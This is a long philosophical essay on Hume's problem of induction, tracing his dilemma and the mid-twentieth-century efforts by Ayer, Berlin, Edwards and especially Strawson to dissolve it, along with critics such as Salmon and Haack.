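# Can the problem of induction be dissolved? The argument, its critics, and what it means for forecasting from trends

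## Hume's argument and how it became the problem of induction, 1739–1926

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inferences from what people have observed to what they have not. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised it in its best-known form in 1739, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer it and whether it needs an answer. The question applies to nearly every belief about the future, such as that bread will nourish us tomorrow, that a drug that worked in trials will work in the clinic, or that a quantity that has doubled every year for a decade will double again. Scientists rely on such inferences, and so do people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence by extending past trends. In the twentieth century, several philosophers claimed that asking for a justification is confused. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what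 Hume argued, and on one premise that he may or may not have held.

In a deductive inference, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. *The Problem of Induction*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: all human beings are mortal; Madonna is a human being; therefore Madonna is mortal. An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. Hume's favourite example was bread. If every loaf that looks a certain way has nourished the person who ate it, he expects the next such loaf to nourish him too, but it might poison him.

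An inductive conclusion adds something to its premises, whereas a deductive one only draws out what they already contain. This gap between premises and conclusion is not in itself a defect, and the sciences need induction because of it. Hume asked what supports the added part. If he had only noticed that induction is not deduction, there would have been little to answer.

### The dilemma

Hume came to this question while working on cause and effect. He thought that examining an unfamiliar object could not reveal what it would do. He imagines Adam on his first day, able to reason perfectly but without experience, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Adam could not work out from the transparency of water that it would drown him. Similarly, when one billiard ball rolls towards another, a hundred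 outcomes are equally conceivable, including both balls stopping or the first bouncing straight back. In Hume's view, people know what will happen only because they have seen flame and heat, or impact and motion, go together every time so far.

Hume asked what connects a record of what has gone together so far to a forecast. His argument first appears in "Of the inference from the impression to the idea", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that if reason made the connection, it would rely on the principle that unobserved cases must resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle. Hume looked for an argument that would establish it and claimed that there could not be one.

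The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his reasoning as a series of numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative (it proceeds by thought alone, without appeal to observation) or probable (it draws on experience).
2. Every inductive inference presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
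4. The denial of the uniformity principle is not a contradiction. So no demonstrative argument supports it.
5. Every probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that same principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose what it sets out to establish. So no probable argument supports the principle either.
7. If no argument supports the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an inductive inference to its conclusion.
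8. If no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an inference to its conclusion, the inference has no justification.

From these it follows that inductive inferences have no justification.

Hume based the fourth premise on what people can imagine. They can imagine something falling from the clouds that looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or trees that flourish in December and wither in June. Hume held that whatever a person can clearly conceive involves no contradiction, so no demonstration can rule it out. This part of the argument has held up well, but it leaves a gap. Because a poisonous loaf is conceivable, nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish, but it does not obviously follow that nobody can prove, by thought alone, that it will *probably* nourish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many later attempts to answer Hume start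 from this gap.

The fifth premise is the charge of circularity. Suppose someone defends the uniformity principle by arguing that nature has been uniform up to now, so it will go on being uniform. This argument is itself an inductive inference, so it relies on the principle it is meant to support.

Hume also considered the reply that bread has a hidden power to nourish, which explains both why past loaves nourished us and why the next one will. He granted the power for the sake of argument and asked why anyone supposes that the next loaf has it. Past meals show at most that those loaves had it at those times. Pointing out that similar-looking things have continued to have similar powers only appeals to past experience again, so the same question recurs without end.

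Another argument in the *Enquiry*, which deserves more attention than it gets, concerns repetition. People expect little after one trial but confidently expect the same result after a hundred similar trials, even though the hundredth case, taken by itself, is no different from the first. Hume argued that if we could discover by reason a connection between bread and nourishment, we should be able to discover it from a single loaf. He could not think of any process of reasoning that would let us draw a conclusion from a hundred cases but not from one. As a modern statistician would point out, a hundred cases rule out far more than one does, provided the observed cases are a fair guide to the unobserved ones, which is the assumption Hume wanted someone to defend.

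Two of the numbered premises need more care than the rest. One is the claim that every inductive inference presupposes the uniformity principle. In the *Treatise*, Hume states the principle as nature continuing "always uniformly the same". This is too strong, because many regularities break down, as he himself says. A weaker version would have to specify which regularities continue, a hard problem that Nelson Goodman made famous in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument survives without any general principle. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf of bread will not nourish us, so no demonstration can show that it will. Any appeal to past loaves threatens to be circular, though without the general principle it takes some work to say what kind of circularity this is.

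The other is the last premise, which moves from "no argument" to "no justification". I will call it the bridging premise. The earlier premises concern only which arguments exist, so a reader can accept all of them and still reject the bridging premise, as many of the philosophers who reply to Hume do.

### What Hume himself concluded

Hume may not have accepted the bridging premise. In the *Treatise* he asks whether reason or imagination carries the mind from a cause to its usual effect, which sounds like a question in psychology. In the *Enquiry* he even allows, with an "if you please", that the conclusion "may justly be inferred" from past experience, and asks only to see the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read him as describing how inductive inference works in the mind, without judging whether people are entitled to it. The Internet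 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later in the *Treatise* Hume gives eight rules for judging causes and effects, including that the same cause always produces the same effect. It would be odd for him to offer these rules if he thought he had shown all such judgements to be worthless.

Other scholars, including Tom Beauchamp, Alexander Rosenberg and Annette Baier, think Hume was arguing more narrowly against the rationalists of his day, who believed that reason could demonstrate at least some conclusions about matters of fact. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hume argues against probable arguments as well as demonstrative ones. If he had only wanted to refute the rationalists, he would not have needed to argue against probable arguments.

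On the older and still more common reading, Hume is a sceptic about induction. Antony Flew and David Stove, who read him this way, accused him of the simple error of counting only deductively valid arguments as good, which would make his conclusion unsurprising and not very interesting. In his doctoral thesis, *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, Millican (1996) rejects that charge and takes a position between the extremes. He finds three senses of the word "reason" in Hume, and argues that separating them shows the argument to be truly sceptical yet consistent with Hume's evident support for empirical science.

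Something like Millican's view seems to fit the texts best. Hume accuses his imagined opponent of "begging the question", a complaint about the quality of an argument that would be out of place in a pure description of mental habits. One of his closing arguments, however, supports only the psychological claim. He says that infants and animals learn from experience, that a child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles, and that no subtle philosophical argument can be the cause. That is true, but it does not settle whether the child's belief is also justified, since an adult might later be able to defend by argument what the child learnt by habit.

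Hume attributed these expectations to custom, or habit, rather than reasoning. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, he described custom as a tendency, produced by repetition, to expect whatever has usually accompanied the thing now present. Someone who has always found heat with flame cannot help expecting heat when they see a flame, much as people cannot help feeling gratitude for a kindness. Custom also explains why a hundred cases can produce an expectation that one case does not, because habits grow with repetition. Hume thought it sensible that something so necessary should depend on instinct, since reason is slow, prone to error and absent in infancy. He remarked on a "pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and the course of human expectations.

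Custom is a serious proposal about why people make inductive inferences, but it gives them little reason to trust those inferences. The harmony Hume admired between human habits and the course of nature has been observed only up to the present, and someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past will equally doubt that this harmony will continue. Hume seems to have known this. He answered the objection that he relied on experience every day like everybody else by saying that he was quite satisfied as an agent, but that as a philosopher he still wanted to learn the foundation of the inference.

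### How the argument became a standing problem

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought Hume had raised a problem about induction in particular, though the logician John Venn was an exception. Hume was also not the first to see the difficulty. In a preface of 1670, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz observed that if people learnt the principles behind induction by induction, they would need further principles to do so, and so on to infinity. This did not trouble Leibniz, because he believed that reason supplied the principles. Immanuel Kant, who replied to Hume in 1781, also thought reason could supply what experience could not, and he concentrated on the concept of causation. In his 1921 treatise on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes complained that John Stuart Mill, the leading nineteenth-century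 writer on scientific method, had never felt the force of Hume's attack, and that Kant's followers had been too busy with their own kind of solution to answer it directly.

By then Bertrand Russell had given the problem the form in which most students still learn it. *On Induction*, a chapter of his *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), does not mention Hume. It opens with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who doubts this may be told that the laws of motion guarantee it, but the only reason to expect those laws to hold tomorrow is that they have held until now. Russell then distinguishes between repetition *causing* animals and people to expect more of the same, which it does, and repetition giving them a *reason* to, which Hume's readers had found hard to keep separate. In his example, the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck.

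Russell's chicken has become the standard example of the problem of induction, though it illustrates hasty induction better than it illustrates Hume's argument. A chicken that had noticed what happened to older chickens could have predicted its own fate by induction. Russell partly concedes this when he says that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the bird. Hume's problem applies equally to the well-informed chicken and the naive one.

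Russell also improved the argument by answering the defence that people have experience of the future, since every past day was once in the future and turned out to resemble the days before it. He replied that this is experience only of past futures, and the question is whether future futures will resemble them. The problem also applies to inferences about the past, since a geologist who applies today's laws to a time before anyone was watching makes the same assumption.

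Russell wanted only some reason to think it likely that the sun will rise, not proof. He therefore stated a principle of induction in terms of probability. The more often things of sort A have been found with things of sort B, and never without them, the more probable it is that the next A will come with a B, and with enough cases the probability approaches certainty. Russell held that experience cannot refute this principle. Someone who has seen only white swans may be right to think it probable that all swans are white, even though some are black, because the probability is relative to what that person has seen. But he held that experience cannot support the principle either, since any argument from examined cases to unexamined ones already uses it. He concluded that people must either accept the principle on its "intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for their expectations.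 He seems to have accepted it. The chapter does not quite say that people know the principle independently of experience, and *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* pieces that view together from remarks elsewhere in the book.

Hume asked only for some reason to think one outcome likelier than another. This modest demand matters for what came later because it is much harder to dismiss than a demand for certainty.

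In October 1926 the philosopher C. D. Broad gave an address at Cambridge to mark three hundred years since the death of Francis Bacon, the English champion of experimental science. *The Philosophy of Francis Bacon* (Broad, 1926) described induction as having a skeleton in its cupboard, which Bacon never suspected and Hume was the first to expose. In Broad's view, Kant's elaborate attempt to dispose of the problem had failed, Mill had tactfully avoided it, and Keynes and the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had reduced it without solving it. Broad hoped that by Bacon's next centenary inductive reasoning, long "the glory of Science", would no longer be "the scandal of Philosophy".

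### Solving, dissolving and accepting

Broad assumed that the problem was real and that somebody ought to solve it. People who try to solve it share that attitude, accepting Hume's question as a good one and offering an argument to answer it. Most of them deny one of his claims about which arguments are available. They may hold that thought alone can show inductive conclusions to be probable, or that an argument from experience is circular but harmlessly so. Others concede that nobody can show inductive conclusions to be even probable, but offer a weaker justification for relying on induction.

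Some philosophers have accepted the sceptical conclusion. They then have to explain how science can still work, for instance by arguing that scientists depend on induction less than people suppose.

To dissolve the problem is to show that the question rests on a mistake and so needs no answer. Someone who does this can agree with Hume that no argument of either kind supports the uniformity principle, and object only to the bridging premise. P. F. Strawson became the best-known defender of this position in 1952. He has to explain why an inference can be reasonable when no argument shows that it is, and why the request for such an argument is a confused one, though it looks natural when Russell makes it about the sunrise. It isn't enough to point out that people are content to rely on induction, which Hume had already said.

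## The case that asking for a justification is a confusion, 1936–1953

Between 1936 and 1949, several philosophers in Britain and America argued that something was wrong with the question Hume had raised and Russell had made popular, though they disagreed about what. Most of them expected a philosophical problem to disappear once someone examined its wording closely enough. Their arguments vary a good deal in quality. Strawson later reused some of them and avoided some of their mistakes, so they are worth examining first.

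### Ayer's fictitious problem

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the philosopher A. J. Ayer introduced English readers to the doctrines of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Ayer applied the same test to questions. If no observation would help answer a question of fact, he concluded that it was not a genuine question, even if it had the grammar of one.

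In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer took the problem of induction to be how to prove that certain generalisations drawn from past experience will also hold in the future. He used Hume's dilemma to argue that nobody could do this, but he described formal principles as tautologies, which record how people have decided to use symbols and so imply no facts about the world. He then went beyond Hume, arguing that because every genuine problem can be solved at least in theory and this one cannot, it is a "fictitious problem" that need not trouble any scientist.

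A sceptic can accept everything except that last step. He agrees with Ayer that no argument supports induction, but he infers that induction has no justification, while Ayer infers that nobody should have asked for one. The inference from "insoluble" to "fictitious" is doubtful even outside philosophy. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only ruler and compass will trisect every angle, which showed that the answer to a good question was no. If Hume proved that no argument supports induction, he may have done the same.

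Ayer made a better point in passing, that it is a mistake to demand a guarantee when one is logically impossible. But Russell had asked only for some reason to think that the sun would probably rise.

Ayer had only the beginnings of a reply to that request. He denied that it is irrational to expect the future to conform to the past, because being rational partly *means* letting past experience guide one's expectations in a particular way. Later in the book he defined a rational belief as one that people reach by the methods they now consider reliable. He accepted that this leaves no absolute standard of rationality, and that beliefs which are rational today might become irrational if people adopted different methods. The definition is awkward because a tribe that consistently consulted and trusted the entrails of birds would seem to meet it. Ayer would presumably answer that we trust scientific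 methods because they have worked, and he did say that success in practice is the only justification that induction has or needs. But past success is a reason for future trust only if induction is already legitimate. This is the circle Hume identified, and Ayer did not try to escape it.

### MacDonald and Berlin

In 1937 the philosopher Margaret MacDonald argued for a similar conclusion from the ordinary use of the word "know". Berlin (1937), in *Induction and Hypothesis*, summarised her argument at length before attacking it. On his account, she thought people use "knowledge" in two different senses. In one, they know things whose denial would break the conventions of their language. In the other, they know things about the world, such as the chemical composition of water, which can be denied without contradiction. Philosophers notice that every step in a deduction comes with a logical guarantee,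 and ask for the same guarantee for induction. MacDonald held that they were asking of one kind of knowledge something that by definition belongs only to the other. If anyone could meet the demand, people could learn about particular events by thinking hard enough about the meanings of words, which is absurd.

Isaiah Berlin, later famous as a historian of ideas, agreed with MacDonald that there could be no guarantee, but he doubted that anyone had held the view she was attacking. Even the most dogmatic rationalist, he thought, had probably never supposed that one could prove the moon uninhabited by deducing it from a definition. On MacDonald's view, people "know" a generalisation when they have run certain tests and stopped looking for more evidence, even though it may turn out false. Berlin replied that this describes a feeling of conviction, which people have also had about a flat earth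 and a dragon that swallows the sun. He thought the hard question was what makes some convictions rational and others not, and he wrote that MacDonald had left it among the unsolved problems of philosophy.

This advanced the dispute because it dropped the demand for certainty. Berlin did not deny that induction differs from deduction, so pointing out the difference is no objection to his view.

Berlin's own account of "rational" moved him surprisingly far towards the position he was criticising. He first rejected the idea that a rational method is simply one that has worked. A gambler who has a long run of luck at roulette is not called a capable scientist, and a scientist whose predictions keep failing does not stop being one for that reason. Berlin proposed instead that an empirical belief is called rational when the believer treats it as a case of a wider pattern, in which features that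 have always appeared in a certain order under certain conditions will continue to do so. On this definition, asking whether it is rational to look for uniformities is asking whether looking for uniformities is looking for uniformities, which Berlin called a pseudo-question. He still regarded induction as a genuine problem, partly because he thought that the uniformity of nature was itself an empirical claim that might be false.

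### Two words under suspicion: "future" and "reason"

Frederick Will, an American philosopher, criticized Russell's remark that people have experience only of past futures and never of future ones. In "Will the Future Be Like the Past?" (1947), he argued that the phrase "the future" is ambiguous. It can refer to events that have not happened yet, such as tomorrow's sunrise, which people will observe when they happen. It can also refer to whatever lies ahead at any moment, so that an event stops being future as soon as it occurs. Nobody can ever observe the future in this second sense, but only because the definition excludes any event that has been observed.

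Will compared the situation to a country whose border keeps moving outwards. The inhabitants predict what they will find just beyond it, the border moves, and they turn out to be right. A sceptic may complain that they have still never seen the land beyond the border, but he is using "beyond" in a way that makes seeing it impossible.

That answers one bad argument for scepticism, which Russell's phrasing does suggest, but it doesn't answer Hume's. The inhabitants' successes all concern land that is now inside the border, and the sceptic is asking why those successes are any evidence about the next strip. He can ask this about a single named morning or a single loaf without using the word "future". He can also ask it about the distant past, as Russell's geologist does, where there is no moving border to cause confusion.

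The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Russell as writing in 1946 that, if nobody can answer Hume, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Paul Edwards replied in *Russell's Doubts About Induction* (1949) that Russell reached such conclusions by changing the meaning of the word "reason". The paper is best remembered for a comparison. Suppose someone announces that there are no physicians in New York, but by "physician" he means a person with a medical degree who can cure any conceivable illness in less than two minutes. He has told us nothing new about New York, and he has not contradicted anybody who said that the city has thousands of doctors. Similarly, Edwards thought, the observation of countless sunrises is a reason to expect another, in the ordinary sense of the word. On his view, someone who denies this must have raised the standard so that only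 a logically conclusive reason will do.

Edwards's comparison is an effective reply to anyone who infers "no reason" from "not certain". It is less clear that Russell did this, given how little he had asked for in 1912. A closer parallel to Russell's doubt would be someone who uses "physician" in the ordinary sense, without redefining it, to mean a person whose treatment makes recovery more likely, and asks how anyone knows that the people with brass plates on their doors can do that. To answer him, Edwards would have to say that having the brass plate is part of what "physician" means. Strawson later said roughly the same about evidence.

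Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a related thought by a different route in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. In remark 481 he imagines a man who claims that information about the past could never convince him that something will happen in the future. Wittgenstein says he would not understand this man, and asks what the man expects to hear and what he would call a ground for such a belief. If facts about the past are not grounds, the man ought to be able to say what would be. Wittgenstein adds that grounds here do not logically imply the thing believed, and that they are not second-best approximations to something that would.

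This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who has to describe the justification he thinks is missing. That is hard for anyone whose only complaint is that induction is not deduction. Hume, however, could have said that he wanted a non-circular argument, of any strength, from the fact that past loaves of bread nourished us to the conclusion that the next one will, even though he believed that nobody would find one.

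### The demand for an induction that is not an induction

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, put quotation marks around the word "justification" in the title he gave to his discussion of induction in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he invited his readers to consider the demand that somebody show induction to be "really a kind of deduction". People who take formal logic as their model of good reasoning easily make this demand without noticing, since an inductive inference, set beside a proof, looks like a proof with a piece missing. The thought behind his treatment can be turned into an argument that the demand contradicts itself:

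1. Anyone who justifies an inductive inference either relies on induction in doing so or does not.
2. The sceptic rejects any justification that relies on induction, because it is circular.
3. Someone who does not rely on induction would have to deduce the conclusion from the evidence.
4. If the conclusion follows deductively from the evidence, the inference is not inductive.
5. So the sceptic wants an inductive inference that is not an inductive inference, and there could be no such thing.

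If this is right, the sceptic is asking for something logically impossible, and science does not fall short by failing to supply it.

Strawson replied to two kinds of philosopher who had hoped to supply the missing justification. The first kind looked for a "supreme premise", perhaps some version of the uniformity principle, which together with the evidence would entail the conclusion. Strawson asked whether this premise could be false. If it could, somebody would have to justify it in turn, and the problem would return. If it could not, it would be a necessary truth, which holds in every possible situation, so adding it to the evidence would rule out nothing that the evidence had left open. The evidence that past loaves nourished us would then have to entail by itself that the next one will, and it plainly doesn't.

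The second kind used the mathematics of probability, in which one can prove theorems about how likely a conclusion is. An old example is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace set out in 1814. If something has happened N times without fail, the probability that it will happen next time is (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 11/12 after ten nourishing loaves. The derivation is sound, but it treats nature like a bag from which someone draws balls independently, and no theorem shows that nature is like that. Strawson objected that every such calculation needs some assumption from outside mathematics, and that assumption still has to be justified. He remarked that on this theory inductions become "the vague sublunary shadows of deductive calculations we cannot make".

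Both replies are strong. The argument from self-contradiction is weaker than either, because its third premise is false, or at least nobody has justified it. Like Hume's argument, it leaves out the possibility of deducing only that the evidence makes the conclusion *likely*, which would leave the inference from evidence to conclusion as inductive as before. Perhaps no such deduction exists, but asking for one is not self-contradictory. Strawson cannot easily deny this, since he too believed in a necessary truth about when evidence gives good support to a conclusion.

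So it matters whether Strawson meant anything as strict as a contradiction. The best support for that reading is the passage about induction turning out to be really a kind of deduction. *Vindicating Strawson* (Hutcheson 1985), a defence of the 1952 chapter, quotes a later passage in which Strawson says he is showing the request for a general justification to be "absurd", which fits the strict reading without requiring it. Near the end he uses his harshest words, calling certain questions "muddled and senseless", but there he is accusing philosophers of treating two questions as one, which they could do without asking for anything impossible. On balance, Strawson seems to have thought the request confused in more than one way. The charge of self-contradiction is a stricter version of one of these criticisms, and it works only against people who want a proof.

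### What "reasonable" means

Strawson's other arguments do not depend on the sceptic wanting a proof. The first of them starts from the meaning of a word, and both the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Hutcheson have set it out in steps. In outline:

1. Being reasonable about things one has not observed means believing a statement to a degree that matches the strength of the evidence for it.
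2. The evidence for a generalisation is stronger the more favourable cases there are and the more varied the circumstances in which people have found them.
3. To form beliefs in this way is to apply inductive standards.
4. So to ask whether it is reasonable to rely on induction is to ask whether it is reasonable to be reasonable. Either the answer is trivially yes, or the question makes no sense.

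Strawson took the first three steps to be analytic, meaning true because of what their words mean, like "a triangle has three sides." If he was right, someone who accepts that ninety loaves from thirty bakeries were all nourishing, but asks whether this gives him any reason to expect the next one to be, shows only that he does not fully understand what "reason" means.

A sceptic can accept the first step, that belief should match the evidence, and add that the evidence from past loaves has no strength. The argument therefore depends on the second step. Hume had puzzled over why a hundred cases should support a conclusion that a single case does not, and Strawson answers that this is part of what it is for evidence to be strong. Someone who followed a counter-inductive rule would expect the future to go against the pattern, so every nourishing loaf would make him more afraid of the next, and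 he would starve. On Strawson's view, this man means something else by "evidence", so he and his neighbours do not disagree about how strong the evidence is. That may well be true as a report on English, but it sounds odd as an account of what has gone wrong with him.

Strawson conceded that pointing out that two phrases describe the same thing was "more apt to produce irritation than relief", and that something more was needed. Hutcheson stresses this concession. Critics from J. O. Urmson onwards complained that Strawson had described how people use words like "reasonable" without saying why they should use them that way. Hutcheson thinks this complaint would be fair if Strawson's chapter had ended after pointing out that the two phrases describe the same thing.

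### Whether the law is legal

Strawson's next argument concerns what it takes for any question of justification to make sense. A person can ask whether a parking fine is legal, because there is a statute to check it against, and he can ask whether the statute is legal where there is a constitution. But if he asks whether the legal system as a whole is legal, he has run out of things to check it against. The same goes, Strawson thought, for induction:

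1. It makes sense to ask whether something is justified only if there is a standard, independent of the thing itself, by which to judge it.
2. For a particular belief about the unobserved, inductive standards do this job.
3. For inductive standards themselves, no independent standard remains.
4. So it makes no sense to ask whether they are justified.

This explains why the confused question looks so natural, which the argument about meaning left unexplained. People ask every day whether some inductive conclusion is justified, and they get answers, such as that a drug trial had too few patients or that a pollster telephoned only people with landlines. Asking the same about all inductive conclusions at once seems a small step, but Strawson claims that it removes what gave the earlier questions their sense. *Dissolving The "Problem" of Induction (1957)*, which builds on hints in Strawson's chapter,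 recommends on these grounds that philosophers give up the general question and study how scientists justify particular inductive procedures, without feeling that a deeper problem remains.

But even if we cannot ask whether a legal system is legal, we can still ask whether it is just or keeps the peace. Similarly, we can ask whether people who follow inductive standards tend to end up with true beliefs. Strawson's first premise doesn't rule this question out, since truth is an independent standard if anything is. Hutcheson therefore reads the argument as showing only that nobody can *validate* induction as a whole, that is, derive it from more basic rules that people already accept. Read this way, the argument looks sound, and Hume could have agreed with it.

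The comparison raises a second worry. France and England have different legal systems, and each is legal by its own standards. If inductive standards are like that, a community with different standards would be just as reasonable as ours, which is the same problem Ayer's account faced in the example of the birds' entrails.

### Why a rival method would need induction

Strawson's third argument goes some way to meet this worry. Suppose that somebody offers a different way of finding out about the unobserved:

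1. The method either succeeds or fails.
2. If it fails, there is no reason to rely on it, and people discover that it fails by looking at its record, which is an inductive test.
3. If it succeeds, its run of successes gives people inductive grounds for relying on it.
4. So any successful rival will have inductive support, and nobody has to choose between it and induction.

In his illustration, a woman predicts the weather by a method that amounts to guessing. She shuts her eyes, thinks of a town, and announces tomorrow's weather there. Nobody has any reason to listen the first time. But after five hundred correct announcements, in all seasons and about towns she has never visited, almost anyone would take an umbrella when she predicts rain. Trusting her is still induction, even for someone who doesn't understand how she does it.

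Berlin held that it would be irrational to be surprised when a roulette player eventually failed, however many times he had won before and under whatever conditions. Strawson's view is more convincing. People put little weight on a short run of luck because they know so much else about roulette wheels, and this knowledge is inductive too. If the run went on for long enough, in enough different casinos, they would do well to suspect a trick or a skill.

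The argument shows that inductive standards, unlike the laws of France, apply to their own competitors. Hutcheson adds the premise that if some method succeeds, induction also succeeds, at least in identifying that method. It follows that if *any* method succeeds, induction does. Hans Reichenbach and his followers offered almost exactly this conclusion as a practical answer to Hume, and Hutcheson infers that their disagreement with Strawson is mostly about words.

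That seems too generous. When Strawson says that a successful method has inductive support, he means one that has succeeded so far. The sceptic grants the weather-woman's five hundred successes and asks what they have to do with her next forecast. Without an answer, an inductive test of a rival method shows only which method would have been the right one to use in the past. The argument is still worth having against someone who claims to have an alternative to induction, but Hume never claimed to have one.

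### A chaotic world, and two questions run together

Strawson's last argument of 1952 distinguishes the success of induction from its reasonableness, and the whole chapter depends on this distinction. He supposed that all the regularities people have observed might stop operating tomorrow, which is logically possible. In such a world, or in one whose regularities were too complicated for anybody to make out, people could not form any specific expectation with much hope of being right. The success of induction is therefore contingent. But Strawson did not think it would become unreasonable to reason inductively there. Once the disorder had gone on for a while, people would have excellent evidence for expecting more of it, and that expectation would be reasonable even if order happened to return the next morning.

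Strawson therefore distinguished two statements. As Hutcheson gives them, the first is that the universe is such that induction will continue to be successful, and the second is that it is rational to have a degree of belief proportional to the strength of the evidence. The first is contingent, and Strawson thought that people have good inductive evidence for it. The second is necessary, so no fact about the universe could make it more or less true. He believed that the traditional problem came from confusing the two, which led philosophers to ask what the universe must be like for inductive procedures to be rational. He called that question muddled and senseless. He said the same of the statement that the validity of induction presupposes the uniformity of nature, which is close to Hume's second premise. On his view, induction needs a fairly uniform world to work, but it would be reasonable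 even without one.

As Hutcheson presents the argument, Strawson finds induction reasonable in our orderly world and in one chaotic world, then jumps to the conclusion that it is reasonable in every possible world. Fifteen years earlier, Berlin had used a malignant demon to imagine stranger worlds. In the first, no causal law has more than one instance, so nobody can collect evidence. Berlin thought that blind guesswork would do better than induction there, although no inhabitant could discover this. In another, features combine at random, so the sight of a table accompanies the feel of one for a while and then unpredictably stops doing so. In the most extreme, every property occurs only once. General words would be useless there, and Berlin doubted that anyone could speak or even think. It is hard to say what a reasonable person would do in these worlds. Strawson could reply that his necessary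 truth is conditional, requiring belief to match the evidence only if there is some. A world without evidence would then be no counterexample, but the principle would imply very little about such a world.

The distinction between a reasonable belief and a true one still holds, since a reasonable belief can be false and an unreasonable one can be true by luck. If Russell's chicken knew only that the farmer had always fed it, it was not foolish to expect breakfast on the day he wrung its neck. People who say after a catastrophe that the experts had no reason for their beliefs often mistake a failed prediction for a bad inference.

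Philosophers disagree about how far the rationality of induction can be separated from its success. The philosopher Elliott Sober summarises Strawson as holding that it is entirely rational to use inductive methods even though people can offer no good reason for expecting them usually to lead to true beliefs. Strawson would have rejected the second part, because he thought the long record of past success was a perfectly good reason to expect success. Sober's summary is accurate only if inductive reasons do not count, and whether they count is the point at issue. Strawson's answer to a doubt about success therefore depends on his earlier claim that many varied and favourable cases are, by the meaning of the words, good evidence. Anyone who found that claim merely verbal will have the same objection to this answer.

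It is also unclear how much of the problem Strawson thought he had dismissed. Hutcheson argues that "the problem of induction" names at least two problems, one about rationality and one about success, and that Strawson rejected only the first as senseless. But he admits that Strawson says in one passage that the only non-trivial way to state the problem is as a muddled question, which leaves no room for a second, legitimate one. Hutcheson's milder reading is easier to defend, but it concedes most of what a reader of Hume wanted, because he can still ask whether meeting inductive standards makes a belief more likely to be true. Strawson replies that past experience strongly suggests it does, which is the reply Hume had called circular in 1739.

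## The objection that Hume's question remains, and the replies, 1950–1998

Strawson's critics mostly accepted his account of how people use the word "reasonable", but objected that it left Hume's question unanswered. They were in the minority for a long time. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher and one of the most persistent critics, recalled in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that most of those who addressed the problem had called it a pseudo-problem, for various reasons. He had argued against that view in several articles in the 1950s and 1960s, and still rejected it.

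### Whether Hume wanted a deduction

Strawson thought people demand a justification of induction because they want it turned into a kind of deduction. If Hume had wanted that, he could have stopped after showing that reasoning alone cannot prove that the next loaf of bread will nourish us. But he also considered arguments from experience, and he rejected them because they were circular, not because they fell short of proof.

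Hume's terms support this complaint. Readers often take "demonstrative" to mean deductive and "probable" to mean inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his argument would then fail, because a deductive argument can establish a fact about the world if it starts from one. For example, if all the loaves in this shop are nourishing and this loaf is from this shop, then this loaf is nourishing. The encyclopedia instead distinguishes the two kinds of reasoning by whether they appeal to observation. On that reading, Hume was looking for any non-circular argument, whatever its form.

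Merlussi's *Os problemas da indução e da dedução* (2012) takes Hume to have been looking for a non-circular premise that, added to the record of past cases, would make an inductive inference deductively valid. If that is right, Strawson's diagnosis fits Hume rather well, but the difficulty remains. Someone can drop the uniformity principle, stop hoping for a valid deduction, and still ask why past loaves are any guide to the next one, but they will get no answer that avoids induction.

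The fullest criticism of Strawson was Salmon's *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), published in *Philosophical Studies*. Salmon agreed that it would be useless to demand that inductive support become deductive support. He said that he and his allies instead used deduction to examine kinds of inference that nobody had yet justified. Using a deductive argument to examine an inductive rule does not make the rule deductive. Deductive logic suits this purpose because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and people can establish it before they know any facts about the world.

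Salmon also thought that distinguishing inductive from deductive support does not yet address the problem. There are countless non-deductive rules for drawing conclusions about the future, including some that make the past irrelevant to it, and we still have to say which one defines inductive support. He therefore described the problem as how to justify a choice among possible rules. He called any non-deductive inference to a matter of fact "inductive", so his candidates include a counter-inductive rule, which Strawson would not call inductive. This difference in usage explains some, but not all, of their disagreement.

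The weakest part of Salmon's answer is the assumption that deduction is already justified. Merlussi, following the philosopher Susan Haack, argues that deduction faces the same difficulty as induction. One example is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A then B". An inductive defence of the rule would be too weak, since it would show only that the conclusions are usually true. A deductive defence might run as follows. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. If they are both true, then, given what "if" means, B is true. So B is true. But the last step of this defence itself uses modus ponens.

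Lewis Carroll made a similar point in an 1895 dialogue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A tortoise accepts that p, and that p implies q, but declines to conclude that q. Achilles adds the premise that if both of these are true, then q is true. The tortoise accepts this and every further premise Achilles adds, but still declines to conclude that q.

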